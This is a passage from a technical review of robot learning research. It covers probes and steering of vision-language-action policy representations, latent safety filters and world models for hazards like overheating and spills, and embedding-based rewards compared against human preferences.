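| Take one spoon without pushing another off the plate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Move an open bag of candy without spilling | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Move an open bag of coffee without spilling | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
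| Pour coffee beans without spilling | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The paper gives the progress probe's average as 0.78, but the six scores in the first column average 0.72. The score for pouring beans is 0.26, which is worse than chance, because the moments following a spill looked more on schedule than normal ones. A robot that spills some beans and keeps pouring stays on its usual timing, so we shouldn't expect a measure of time remaining to detect the spill.

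Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that π0.5's representation may hardly change when a few beans miss the bowl. But FAIL-Detect scored 0.74 using the same representations, which counts against this and suggests that the progress label is at least part of the problem. Both explanations are uncertain. The probe's score rose to 0.84 when the pouring task was left out of its training, which would be surprising if it could not detect the spill, and 20 runs are too few to tell which figure is typical.

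### An instruction for a different fruit

To test strong decodability, the first study replayed demonstrations but changed one word of the instruction, for instance from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The images still showed the arm moving towards the pear, so progress on the apple task should have been close to zero. The probe with the R² of 0.95 gave nearly the same readings as before, so for this probe progress is not strongly decodable.

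That result is partly due to probing the first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine words with images. If it hadn't combined them at all, the average *z* would be the sum of an image part and a text part, and replacing "pear" with "apple" would shift a linear probe's output by the same amount whatever the arm was doing. No linear probe could then detect whether the arm was approaching the fruit named in the instruction.

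The team therefore trained a new probe at layer 10, adding the changed instructions as examples labeled τ = 1, meaning no progress. An extra loss term pushed the probe's reading higher under the changed instruction than under the original, by a margin that grew as the demonstration advanced. The new probe's reading stayed near 1 when the instruction named the wrong fruit and fell normally when it named the right one. Its R² on the original instructions was only 0.33. By the same calculation as before, that is a typical error of 24%, not far below the 29% from always guessing the midpoint.

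Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but it doesn't meet their definition, which requires a probe to follow the change without retraining. The researchers trained this probe on changed instructions and a label they assigned. Its success still shows that layer 10 contains some information about whether the instruction fits what is happening. But a readout that detects a mismatch between the word and the scene, and otherwise estimates the time, could produce the same curves.

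The robot doesn't seem to act on that information. In the fruit task, the policy had largely memorised where to go. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, it still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of two fruits, it grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 runs and otherwise mostly reached for the old location.

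### Encoded but outweighed

Other policies fail in the same way. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies, including π0.5, in scenes with several objects within reach. The instructions requested an object other than the one that usually went with the scene. In simulation, the policies went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real robots, π0.5 picked up the requested object in 5.8% of trials. Yet linear probes identified the requested object from π0.5's representation almost perfectly.

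This is strong evidence that a network can encode information without using it, but the probe result is less impressive than it sounds because the probes read the representations of the instruction's words. "Milk" and "ketchup" are different inputs, so a probe can tell them apart as long as the network hasn't erased the difference. To pick up the milk, the network must also connect the word to a particular carton in the image.

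Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested that connection in world action models, which are robot policies that predict future video and actions together. Their probe classified each image patch by whether it belonged to the object named in the instruction. For an ordinary model, the probe's accuracy averaged 51.5% across layers, where chance is 50%. After further training on demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions, the probe's accuracy rose to 77.5%, and the robot's success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%.

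They propose that two signals compete inside the ordinary model. Suppose it habitually reaches for cup B. The representation of a cup's patches is then the sum of its appearance, *v*, a habit signal *P* if it is cup B, and an instruction signal *I* if the instruction names it. The difference between the patches of A and B is

$$\Delta_A = (v_A - v_B) - P + I \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_B = (v_A - v_B) - P - I$$

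when the instruction names A and B respectively. Half the difference between these two is *I*, so researchers can compute the instruction signal and amplify it inside the model. On picking tasks where the instruction goes against habit, this raised success from 3.8% to 53.0% without any retraining. Moving the habit signal to the named object instead raised it to 50.8%.

Amplifying the instruction signal helped, so the signal must have some path to the robot's actions. These policies do use the instruction, but habit usually outweighs it. A policy can use an instruction weakly, and a test that only checks whether behaviour flips will miss that. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes a similar point. Earlier work by Grant and colleagues had found that visual information alone recovers nearly the same behaviour, but small changes of wording still alter the computation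 that leads to the action.

Ji and colleagues also turned the probe into a training method. They added a loss that trains linear readouts to mark the named object in the image, then discarded the readouts before testing. Success on instructions that go against habit rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The method needs no new demonstrations, but it needs labels showing which part of each image is the named object.

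### Why steering can fail

The steering test failed for progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's representation at the first layer so that the probe there read 20% more progress, but probes at the later layers showed no change. The resulting actions also stayed far from the demonstrator's actions at the later stage, whereas the unmodified policy, used as a baseline, had close to zero error. The team concludes that progress isn't steerable, but notes that it tried only one direction at one layer with one strength.

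A policy may use a feature even if shifting the representation along the probe's weights doesn't change the robot's behavior. Suppose two numbers in the representation, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both track the tilt of a mug, and the policy uses only $z_1$. If $z_2$ is slightly less noisy, the probe may put nearly all its weight on $z_2$. The shift then changes mainly $z_2$, so the probe's output indicates a tipped mug but the arm moves as before, even though the policy uses tilt through $z_1$.

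The test for progress was also demanding, because the right movement 20% further into a task depends on where the arm and the fruit will be by then, and a single number can't specify that. Even a policy that used an estimate of progress might fail to produce the right movement.

Steering has worked for other features. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted probes to π0.5's own runs and, at every step, shifted the representation by the smallest amount that brought the reading into a desired range. In one test, a real robot arm had to pick up a mug full of coffee. People prefer that it use the handle, because grasping the rim puts a gripper finger in the liquid. The unmodified policy used the handle in 14% of 50 runs, a policy given a more explicit instruction in 46%, and the steered policy in 74%. In another test, the steered robot chose a banana over a metal fork for a blender in all 50 runs, compared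 with 52% without steering.

Every method in the coffee test picked up the mug, so comparing success rates would not have shown how often each one put a finger in the coffee, which anyone about to drink it would care about. The experiment shows that π0.5 encodes the type of grasp and uses that information. It doesn't show that π0.5 distinguishes good grasps from bad ones. The researchers decided that the handle was better, and without intervention the policy put a finger in the coffee 86% of the time.

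The two studies also set different standards. Buurmeijer and colleagues call a feature controllable if an intervention brings the outcome into a target range, such as any grasp by the handle. Steerability requires the actions to match what the policy would have done if the feature had been different. Grasp type may also be easier to steer because the policy already produces both kinds of grasp.

### Probes that take the next action into account

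A full mug may be perfectly upright now and still be about to spill. Whether it does depends on what the arm does next, and an ordinary probe gives the same reading whether the robot is going to slide the mug sideways or turn its wrist. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that a probe for a robot should therefore predict the value a quantity will have after a given sequence of actions *u*:

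$$\psi(\text{state after } u) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(u).$$

Here ψ is the quantity, such as the mug's height, and λ(*x*) is the representation of the current state. The probe's weights γ(*u*) depend on the actions, but the formula is still linear in the representation.

The first theorem is that, for a broad class of smooth physical systems, suitable representations exist. Given any finite set of physical quantities and any margin of error, there is a finite list of numbers from which linear probes of this kind can predict every quantity within that margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a representation or that the list will be short. The second theorem is about steering. If the probe is exact and the policy has a particular mathematical form, moving the representation in a direction derived from the probe never lowers the expected future value of the probed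 quantity. Real VLAs don't have that form, so for them the theorem is only a guide to what to look for.

The team then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on a simulated task with a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug. At 404 moments they restored the simulator and tried 32 short action sequences. An ordinary probe read the mugs' current heights with an R² of about 0.96, but the same readings reached only 0.64 and 0.62 as forecasts of the heights after the actions. Adding a term that depends on both the representation and the actions raised this to 0.95 and 0.96.

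Much of that gain is possible without giving the probe the actions. Adding a term based on the representation alone already raised the forecasts to 0.92 for both mugs. The policy computes its intended movement from this same representation, and the sequences the team tried were that movement and small variations on it. The representation therefore already contains a good deal of information about what the robot is about to do. Giving the probe the actions makes a clearer difference in predicting how far each mug moves. For the sideways position of the yellow-and-white mug, the R² was 0.66 from the representation alone and 0.90 with the combined term.

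The steering results may help explain the failure with progress. For seven quantities, Jeong and colleagues compared the direction along which an ordinary probe reads a value with a direction that also takes into account how the policy turns its representation into actions. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised the white mug by a median of 12.9 millimetres along the second direction and lowered it by 2.2 millimetres along the ordinary one. The second direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test states. But the team intervened just before the small network that outputs the actions, where they could calculate the right direction directly. The shift in progress had to persist through all the later layers of π0.5, and nobody has yet shown that a shift along a better direction would persist.

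A related approach looks for where information is lost before the robot acts. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) gives a VLA questions that it answers by choosing an object or place, and trains probes for the correct answer at every layer of both the language model and the part that generates actions. If the probes recovered the answer well from the language model but poorly from the action-generating part, that would suggest the knowledge is lost between the two.

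Jeong and colleagues probed only positions and distances, which a simulator reports exactly. The same kind of probe could in principle predict whether a planned turn of the arm would spill coffee from a mug. To train it, someone would have to record spills, including those in demonstrations that ended with the mug in the right place and counted as successes.

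## Do world models register the hazards people want avoided?

To avoid a hazard, a robot has to predict it while there is still time to stop. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested whether world models can help robots do this for two hazards that a camera shows poorly, overheating wax and spilling rice. The safety system left a pan of wax on a hot plate in 17 of 20 trials when it used only colour images, but lifted the pan every time when it also used an infrared camera.

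### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take by predicting its consequences with a world model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method for hazards that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

Let *z* be the representation of the current image and *f*(*z*, *a*) the world model's prediction of the representation after an action *a*. A classifier ℓ, trained on examples labelled safe and unsafe, gives a positive number for safe states and a negative one for unsafe states. The classifier judges only the present, but a pan can be at a safe temperature and already be impossible to save. The filter therefore also learns a value

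$$V(z) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\,\},$$

which is the worst classifier score the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the safest action. (The version used in training also discounts the distant future.) Suppose the score is 0.6 now and will fall to 0.3 if the robot lifts the pan, or to −0.4 if it doesn't. Then *V* is 0.3, because the robot can still lift the pan. If even lifting led to −0.1, *V* would be −0.1, and the robot could no longer prevent the failure.

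Before each action, the filter predicts the next representation and looks up its value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback policy trained on the model's predicted futures to choose the safest action. Both the value and the fallback depend only on the representation *z*, so the robot treats a hot pan and a cool pan the same way if they have the same *z*.

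The world models for the wax task were only partly self-supervised. They learned to reconstruct images and predict future representations, but Kim and colleagues also used the classifier's errors to adjust the encoder. This directly trained the encoder to keep any detectable sign of the hazard.

### A pan that looks the same hot or cool

In the wax task, a robot arm holds a pan over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm up and down, and labelled a state unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. Some of the wax has usually melted visibly by then, but before it melts, colour images give little information about the temperature. They call this an estimation gap, meaning that the current observation isn't enough to determine whether the current state is safe.

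They compared three world models. The third received only colour images, but during training it had to reconstruct the infrared images too.

| Input to the model | Images it learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

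The colour-only filter intervened, on average well before the limit, but its fallback usually left the pan where it was, so detecting the need to intervene evidently wasn't enough to select the right action. With only 20 trials, the true rate of lifting the pan is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4% to 39%).

A simulation shows how a filter can learn such a useless fallback. A small vehicle drives across a hot plate and must leave before it burns. In infrared images it glows brighter as it heats up, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. The filter with infrared learned to accelerate off the plate. The colour-only filter learned to stay on it, because the classifier detected a failure in the predicted futures only once the vehicle looked burnt, and staying on the plate kept that damage out of view.

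### A spill that hasn't happened yet

The revised version of the study adds a task in which a robot tilts a bottle that may contain rice. A colour camera clearly shows rice once it is on the table, but the spill is hard to predict from earlier images. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. They compared a world model that received only colour images with one that also received images from a touch sensor, which can respond to the bottle's weight.

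For many of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a lower risk than the model with touch did. This difference barely showed in the overall scores on recorded data, where the F1 score for predicting outcomes 16 steps ahead was 0.988 for the colour-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch. The two models rarely disagreed, but when they did, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. An average over all recordings can hide a difference that occurs only just before a spill.

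### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Kim and colleagues wanted a number that would reveal an estimation gap before anyone deployed the robot. They used the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the image. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image. We can compute *H*(*Y*) from how often the hazard occurs, but *H*(*Y* | *X*) depends on the true probability of the hazard given each image, which nobody knows.

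A linear probe supplies an estimate by giving a probability *Q* that the state is unsafe. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and it equals the remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's own mistakes:

$$H(P,Q) = H(Y \mid X) + D(P \,\Vert\, Q), \qquad D(P \,\Vert\, Q) \ge 0.$$

Replacing *H*(*Y* | *X*) with the cross-entropy therefore can't overstate the information, apart from sampling error. Dividing by *H*(*Y*) puts the result on a common scale:

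$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{H(P,Q)}{H(Y)}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the hazard's overall frequency scores 0. On the wax task, the probe scored 0.22 on colour images and 0.80 on infrared images. Its accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%. In the simulation, the scores were 0.18 and 0.91, and the accuracies were 86% and 98%.

Accuracy is especially misleading when the hazard is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show an overheating pan. The entropy of the label is

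$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show hazards, and we treat any predicted chance of a hazard below 50% as "safe". A probe that ignores the image and always outputs 5% is right in 950 cases, so its accuracy is 95%, but its score is 0. Now suppose a better sensor flags 125 images that include all 50 hazards. The chance of a hazard in a flagged image is 40%, so "safe" is still the more likely answer and accuracy stays at 95%. But only the flagged images are still uncertain, at 0.971 bits each. That averages 0.121 bits over all 1,000 images, compared with 0.286 bits for the first probe, so the score is 1 − 0.121/0.286 = 0.58. A robot could use this sensor by being careful in the 125 flagged cases, even though the sensor is no more accurate than the first probe.

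The score has limits as a diagnosis. For the wax, the team trained the probe on 32 recordings and tested it on 4, so small differences in score mean little. A low score can also come from a weak probe. Because the score describes single observations, it doesn't detect failures to predict what happens next. In the rice task, colour images scored 0.96, but only for whether a spill had already happened.

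### Extra sensors in training, extra caution in use

The third row of the wax table is for a model that used the infrared camera only in training, as a remedy for the estimation gap. Its encoder read the temperature no better than the colour-only model's, scoring 0.15, because reconstructing infrared images in training adds nothing to what the colour camera records. But its predictions of what would happen after an action were nearly as good as those of the model that received infrared images, with an F1 of 0.943 against 0.986. Lifting the pan lowers the risk whatever the current temperature, so a model can learn which action is safer without an accurate estimate of how hot the wax is. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether the gain comes from a better representation or from better predictions. The drawback is that this filter often stepped in too early, when the wax was still far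 from the limit.

For the rice, they kept the same model and changed how cautiously the robot used it. They recorded 50 spills and noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for each. They then set the robot's threshold at the sixth-lowest of these values, which was designed to miss at most about 12% of future spills. This technique, conformal calibration, works with any model as long as future spills resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch. For the colour-only model it was 0.02, so the robot had to stop whenever the predicted spill risk reached 2%.

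Calibration gave both robots the same protection. With a full bottle, each completed the pouring motion in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, the robot with touch completed the motion in 60% of trials and the colour-only robot in 18%. Calibration can therefore make up for a poor representation, but the resulting robot also refuses to do harmless things.

### What the sensor lacks and what the encoder drops

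A hazard can be missing from a representation because the sensor never recorded it or because the encoder discarded it. The camera turns a scene *x* into an image *g*(*x*), and the encoder turns that image into a representation *E*(*g*(*x*)). Two scenes that produce the same image therefore have the same representation, whichever encoder is used. If the images differ but the representations are the same, a different encoder could separate the scenes.

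Kim and colleagues mainly tested the first kind of loss. They chose hazards that a camera shows poorly and compared the camera with a sensor that shows them well. Their score can't fully separate the two kinds of loss, because the probe reads the encoder's output instead of the raw image. In the wax task, the two colour-input models received the same kind of image but lifted the pan at very different rates, so a missing sensor can't explain the whole failure, and the training target also mattered.

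In the second kind of loss, training discards something visible, as it did with the small objects that LeWM failed to encode. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) directly tests whether this happens with a hazard. In the simulation, a ball moves through a maze with a block in a random place. The camera shows the block, and the encoder also receives the ball's position and velocity as numbers. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same push causes a collision in one scene and is safe in the other. They calibrated every safety filter to let through about 2% of all dangerous actions.

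| | World model trained without safety labels | World model trained with safety labels | Separate encoder trained only on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Dangerous actions accepted when the block is the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model represented the two scenes of a pair almost identically, even though its training included an inverse-dynamics loss. Their representations were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of scenes from different pairs. The model probably separated them so little because the block never moves, and the ball's position and velocity are usually enough to predict what comes next and to infer the push.

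The second row also shows that a filter calibrated to limit errors across all hazards can still protect poorly against one of them. All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended, but the first accepted 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because it caught nearly all the collisions with walls, which are always in the same places.

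Adding safety labels to the world model's training did little, while a separate encoder trained on the same labels retained information about the block. The separate encoder's success shows that the images contained enough information to avoid most of these collisions. The comparison doesn't rule out a shared encoder, because the separate encoder had a different architecture, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the two world models only once, with a single weight on the labels.

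Driving models show a similar loss of detail. *RiskWorld* (2026) describes a system that uses V-JEPA 2 features to identify the source of danger on the road. Its F1 score fell from 63.0 to 54.6 when the researchers removed the visual features of individual objects but kept the summary of the whole scene.

### Crashes that training videos leave out

A world model can fail to predict even a large, clearly visible hazard if its training videos rarely show what such hazards lead to. Ordinary driving recordings contain many risky moments but almost no crashes, because the drivers usually brake in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what models learn from such data, using 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash and starting predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The models receive the current image and the car's own path, but not the movements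 of other road users.

Even when started half a second before impact, two existing world models, Vista and GEM, generated the crash in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. In the other scenes, their own car often left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle did not close, and sometimes the other vehicle disappeared. A new model, trained partly on accident videos, generated the crash in 86% of the scenes. It also generated crashes for 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the older models.

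The new model's loss gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users, because the background would otherwise dominate the error. In a separate test, this weighting made generated road users follow prescribed paths more closely, especially pedestrians, who take up little of the picture. That test doesn't show how much of the improvement in predicting crashes comes from the loss rather than the accident videos.

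### Why an alarm may stay silent

Two methods try to protect a robot from errors in its world model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious when the model's predicted representation differs from the one the encoder then computes from the camera. This helps when a simulated car enters a slippery patch and travels farther than predicted. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead has the robot plan for the worst outcome that is plausible under its model, which reduced failures on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%. Both methods work only if the hazard affects the representation or its predicted changes.

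In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) considered a case without such an effect, in which a cart balances a pole and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position. Two simulated runs had identical representations at every moment, yet one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. The pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the world model could predict every representation correctly while the cart left the track. An alarm based only on the representation and the actions could not have told the two runs apart.

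The researchers then trained small encoders with an added loss for recovering the cart's position. The typical error in recovering the position fell from 13.9 centimetres to 0.6. They estimated that a safety guarantee was possible for at least some states with 29 of the 30 encoders trained this way, but with none of the 29 usable encoders trained without the added loss. The error in predicting the next representation did not reflect this difference. These encoders received the cart's true state instead of images, and the researchers had to specify in advance that the cart's position mattered.

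## Do distances in a learned embedding follow human preferences?

Each of these safety filters needed people to specify which states are unsafe. Distances in a representation, or embedding, can serve as a reward without such labels. As with the V-JEPA 2 planner, the user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the robot earns more reward the closer it comes to that picture. This can work well when people care only about reaching the goal. In simulated tasks where the user also cared how the robot got there, distances in standard encoders had almost no correlation with what the user wanted. Adjusting one of these encoders with 150 rankings of videos raised the correlation to about 0.6.

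### From distance to reward

*XIRL* (2021), a method for passing a task from one kind of robot body to another, defines the reward for a camera image *o* as

$$r(o) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(o) - g \rVert^2,$$

where φ is the encoder, *g* is the average representation of the last frames of all the demonstration videos, and κ sets the scale. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) uses nearly the same formula and states the assumption behind it, which is that two frames far apart in the representation are also far apart in task progress.

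The formula also assumes that the demonstrations succeed. If one in five ends with the mug on its side, *g* lies a fifth of the way from the embedding of the upright mug to that of the tipped one. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies the case where some demonstrations fail.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, instead reward the robot at each step for reducing its distance to a goal picture:

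$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

Here *g* is the picture itself. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the first distance minus the last. Suppose an encoder gives a forbidden zone a lot of weight, so the distances along a path through it are 3, 5, 1 and 0. The rewards are −2, 4 and 1, a total of 3. A path around the zone, with distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0, also earns 3. When the robot leaves the zone, it gets back everything it lost on entering. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the path through the zone earns only 0.03 less than the path around it. The XIRL formula adds up the distances themselves, so it can penalize the crossing properly, but only if the encoder gives the zone some weight.

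### Making distance follow time

Demonstration videos contain a free label, the time at which each frame occurs. Several methods use it to shape distances.

Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), from Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, compares two videos of the same activity, such as pouring from a teapot and pouring from a wine bottle. It takes frame *i* of the first video, finds the nearest frame in the second, and then finds the frame in the first video nearest to that one. If the representation captures the stage of the task, the search returns to frame *i*. Training uses weighted averages instead of single nearest frames, and minimizes

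$$\frac{(i - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \sigma,$$

where μ is the average position to which the search returns and σ is its spread. This favours features that mark the same moment in both videos, such as the hand touching the container. One of the paper's measures, Kendall's tau, checks whether matched frames occur in the same order in both videos. A pour that spills halfway through can still get a perfect score.

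R3M, from Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, learns from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of people's everyday activities. For three successive frames *i*, *j* and *k* of a video, its main loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)} + e^{-d(i,\text{other})}},$$

where *d* is distance in the representation and "other" is a frame from a different video. The loss falls when frame *i* is closer to *j*, the nearer frame in time, than to the other two. R3M also learns to match changes in the scene with people's written descriptions of them, so it isn't purely self-supervised. Nair and colleagues built it as an input for robot policies, not as a source of rewards.

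VIP, short for value-implicit pre-training, uses Ego4D without the descriptions. It trains the distance between a frame and the last frame of a clip to equal the discounted number of steps between them. For a frame *n* steps from the end, that is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is slightly below 1. Near the goal, the distance is roughly the number of frames left.

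*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds language, so the user can describe the goal instead of photographing it. LIV trains on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. It combines VIP's loss with one that pulls the last frame of each clip towards its caption and away from other captions' frames. Because the caption is matched only with the last frame, a word like "carefully" can affect the representation only if the result of taking care is visible in that frame.

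Distances that track time can be useful rewards. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks filmed from three angles, a planner that maximized VIP's reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and more search raised this to 44%. Planners using distances from other encoders, including R3M, often did worse with more search, probably because they found images that scored well without the task being done. R3M's distances were poor rewards even though its features were good inputs for a policy.

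Ma and colleagues also tested VIP on a real robot arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. They compared plain imitation with imitation that gives more weight to the steps VIP rewards most. The weighting raised success from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. Each success rate comes from only ten trials. In all four tasks, success meant reaching the right end state.

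### Comparing whole videos

RAPL, the method introduced earlier that trains an encoder on ranked videos, compares the robot's whole video with a good demonstration instead of a single goal picture. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, describe it in an extended version of their earlier paper. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match all the frames of one video with all the frames of another:

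$$d = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c(t,t')\,\mu_{t,t'}.$$

The cost *c*(*t*, *t′*) is the distance between frame *t* of the robot's video and frame *t′* of the demonstration. Every frame has a weight of 1/*T*, all of which must be matched. The matching μ specifies how much of one frame's weight goes to the other.

Suppose, in a three-frame example, that the encoder gives each frame two numbers: the object's distance from the goal, and a zone reading of 3 inside a forbidden zone and 0 outside. The expert pushes the object around the zone, while the robot pushes it straight through. For simplicity, the cost is the sum of the differences in the two numbers.

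| Robot's frame | Expert 1: (2, 0) | Expert 2: (1, 0) | Expert 3: (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2: (1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal matching pairs the first frame with the first, the second with the second and the third with the third. Each pair has a weight of one third, so the distance is (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1. The reward for each of the robot's frames is minus its contribution to this distance, so the rewards are 0, −1 and 0, and the penalty falls on the frame inside the zone.

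Suppose a second robot avoids the zone but moves a little slowly, with frames (2, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 0). Its distance from the expert is 0.5/3 = 0.17, so it ranks above the robot that crossed the zone. But if the encoder ignores the zone, the crossing video gets the same embeddings as the expert's, so its distance is 0 and the robot that crossed the zone ranks higher.

RAPL uses people's rankings to prevent this. For a triplet of videos ranked best, middle and worst, it treats the middle video as more similar to the best one than the worst is, and gives this ordering the probability

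$$P = \frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})} + e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}.$$

If the expert's video is ranked best, the careful one second and the crossing worst, *P* is 0.70 with the zone reading and 0.46 without it. Training adjusts the encoder to raise *P* over all the ranked triplets, which here means giving the zone reading more weight.

In practice, the software uses an approximation that spreads each frame's weight over several others. The matching also ignores the order of the frames, so the expert's video played backwards would match the original perfectly. This matters little when every attempt starts from the same place, but it would matter for a preference about order, such as wiping the counter before putting the dishes on it.

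### Progress through a forbidden zone

In the first simulated task, a robot pushes an object to a goal on a flat surface. The simulated user wants the object to stay out of a marked zone, and has the reward

$$r^* = -(\text{distance to goal}) - 2 \cdot [\text{object too close to the zone}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the object is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 from the goal in four successive frames and is in the zone in the second. The user's reward goes from −1.0 down to −2.6 before it recovers to −0.3 and 0. A reward that measures only progress goes from −1.0 to −0.6, −0.3 and 0, so it rises even as the robot enters the zone.

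The TCC reward made this kind of mistake. It stayed high in example videos that the simulated user disliked, as long as the robot was getting closer to the goal. A policy trained on RAPL's reward succeeded in about 80% of trials in this task, about as often as one trained on the user's true reward.

In the second task, the user wants the robot to push two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. The reward is the negative sum of the farther object's distance to the goal and the distance between the two objects. TCC again did poorly, because pushing one object to the goal makes the image look more like the goal picture. The third task, clutter, adds more objects in various colours. The user wants the two rectangular blocks pushed together and the cubes left where they are, and doesn't care about colour.

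TCC does well when reaching the goal is all that matters. Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference from the flat version of the second task and retrained both methods. TCC with 500 demonstrations then succeeded about as often as RAPL with 150 rankings. TCC's trouble with the other tasks therefore comes from what it measures, not from a general inability to produce rewards.

### How closely the rewards matched

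The researchers then used a more realistic simulation of a Franka robot arm to measure how well each method's reward followed the true one. For each of 100 videos, they compared the two rewards over time using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the frames in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column shows results for rewards trained on videos of the Franka arm and tested on a different arm, a Kuka.

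| Reward | Human input to the encoder | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | Image labels, 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct preference learning | Image labels, 150 rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, fine-tuned on task images | None | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| R3M | Written descriptions | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet encoder | Image labels | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
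| MVP | None | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

MVP is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Direct preference learning trains a network to output the reward instead of adjusting distances. The other rows use optimal transport to compare the robot's video with expert demonstrations, so they differ only in the encoder.

The policies trained on these rewards differed even more. The policy trained on RAPL's reward succeeded in about 70% of trials, again similar to the one trained on the true reward, while none of the others got much above 10%. Every policy received the exact positions of the objects, so poor vision in the policy can't explain the failures. Direct preference learning also failed, despite its correlation of 0.38. A reward can evidently be right fairly often and still produce a policy that fails, because training pushes the robot towards behavior the reward overestimates.

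RAPL's success rate fell with fewer rankings, from about 70% with 150 to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct preference learning improved with 300 rankings but still did much worse than RAPL. Maps of the image areas that contributed most to its representation suggest that it relied on the arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal.

### Encoded but not weighted

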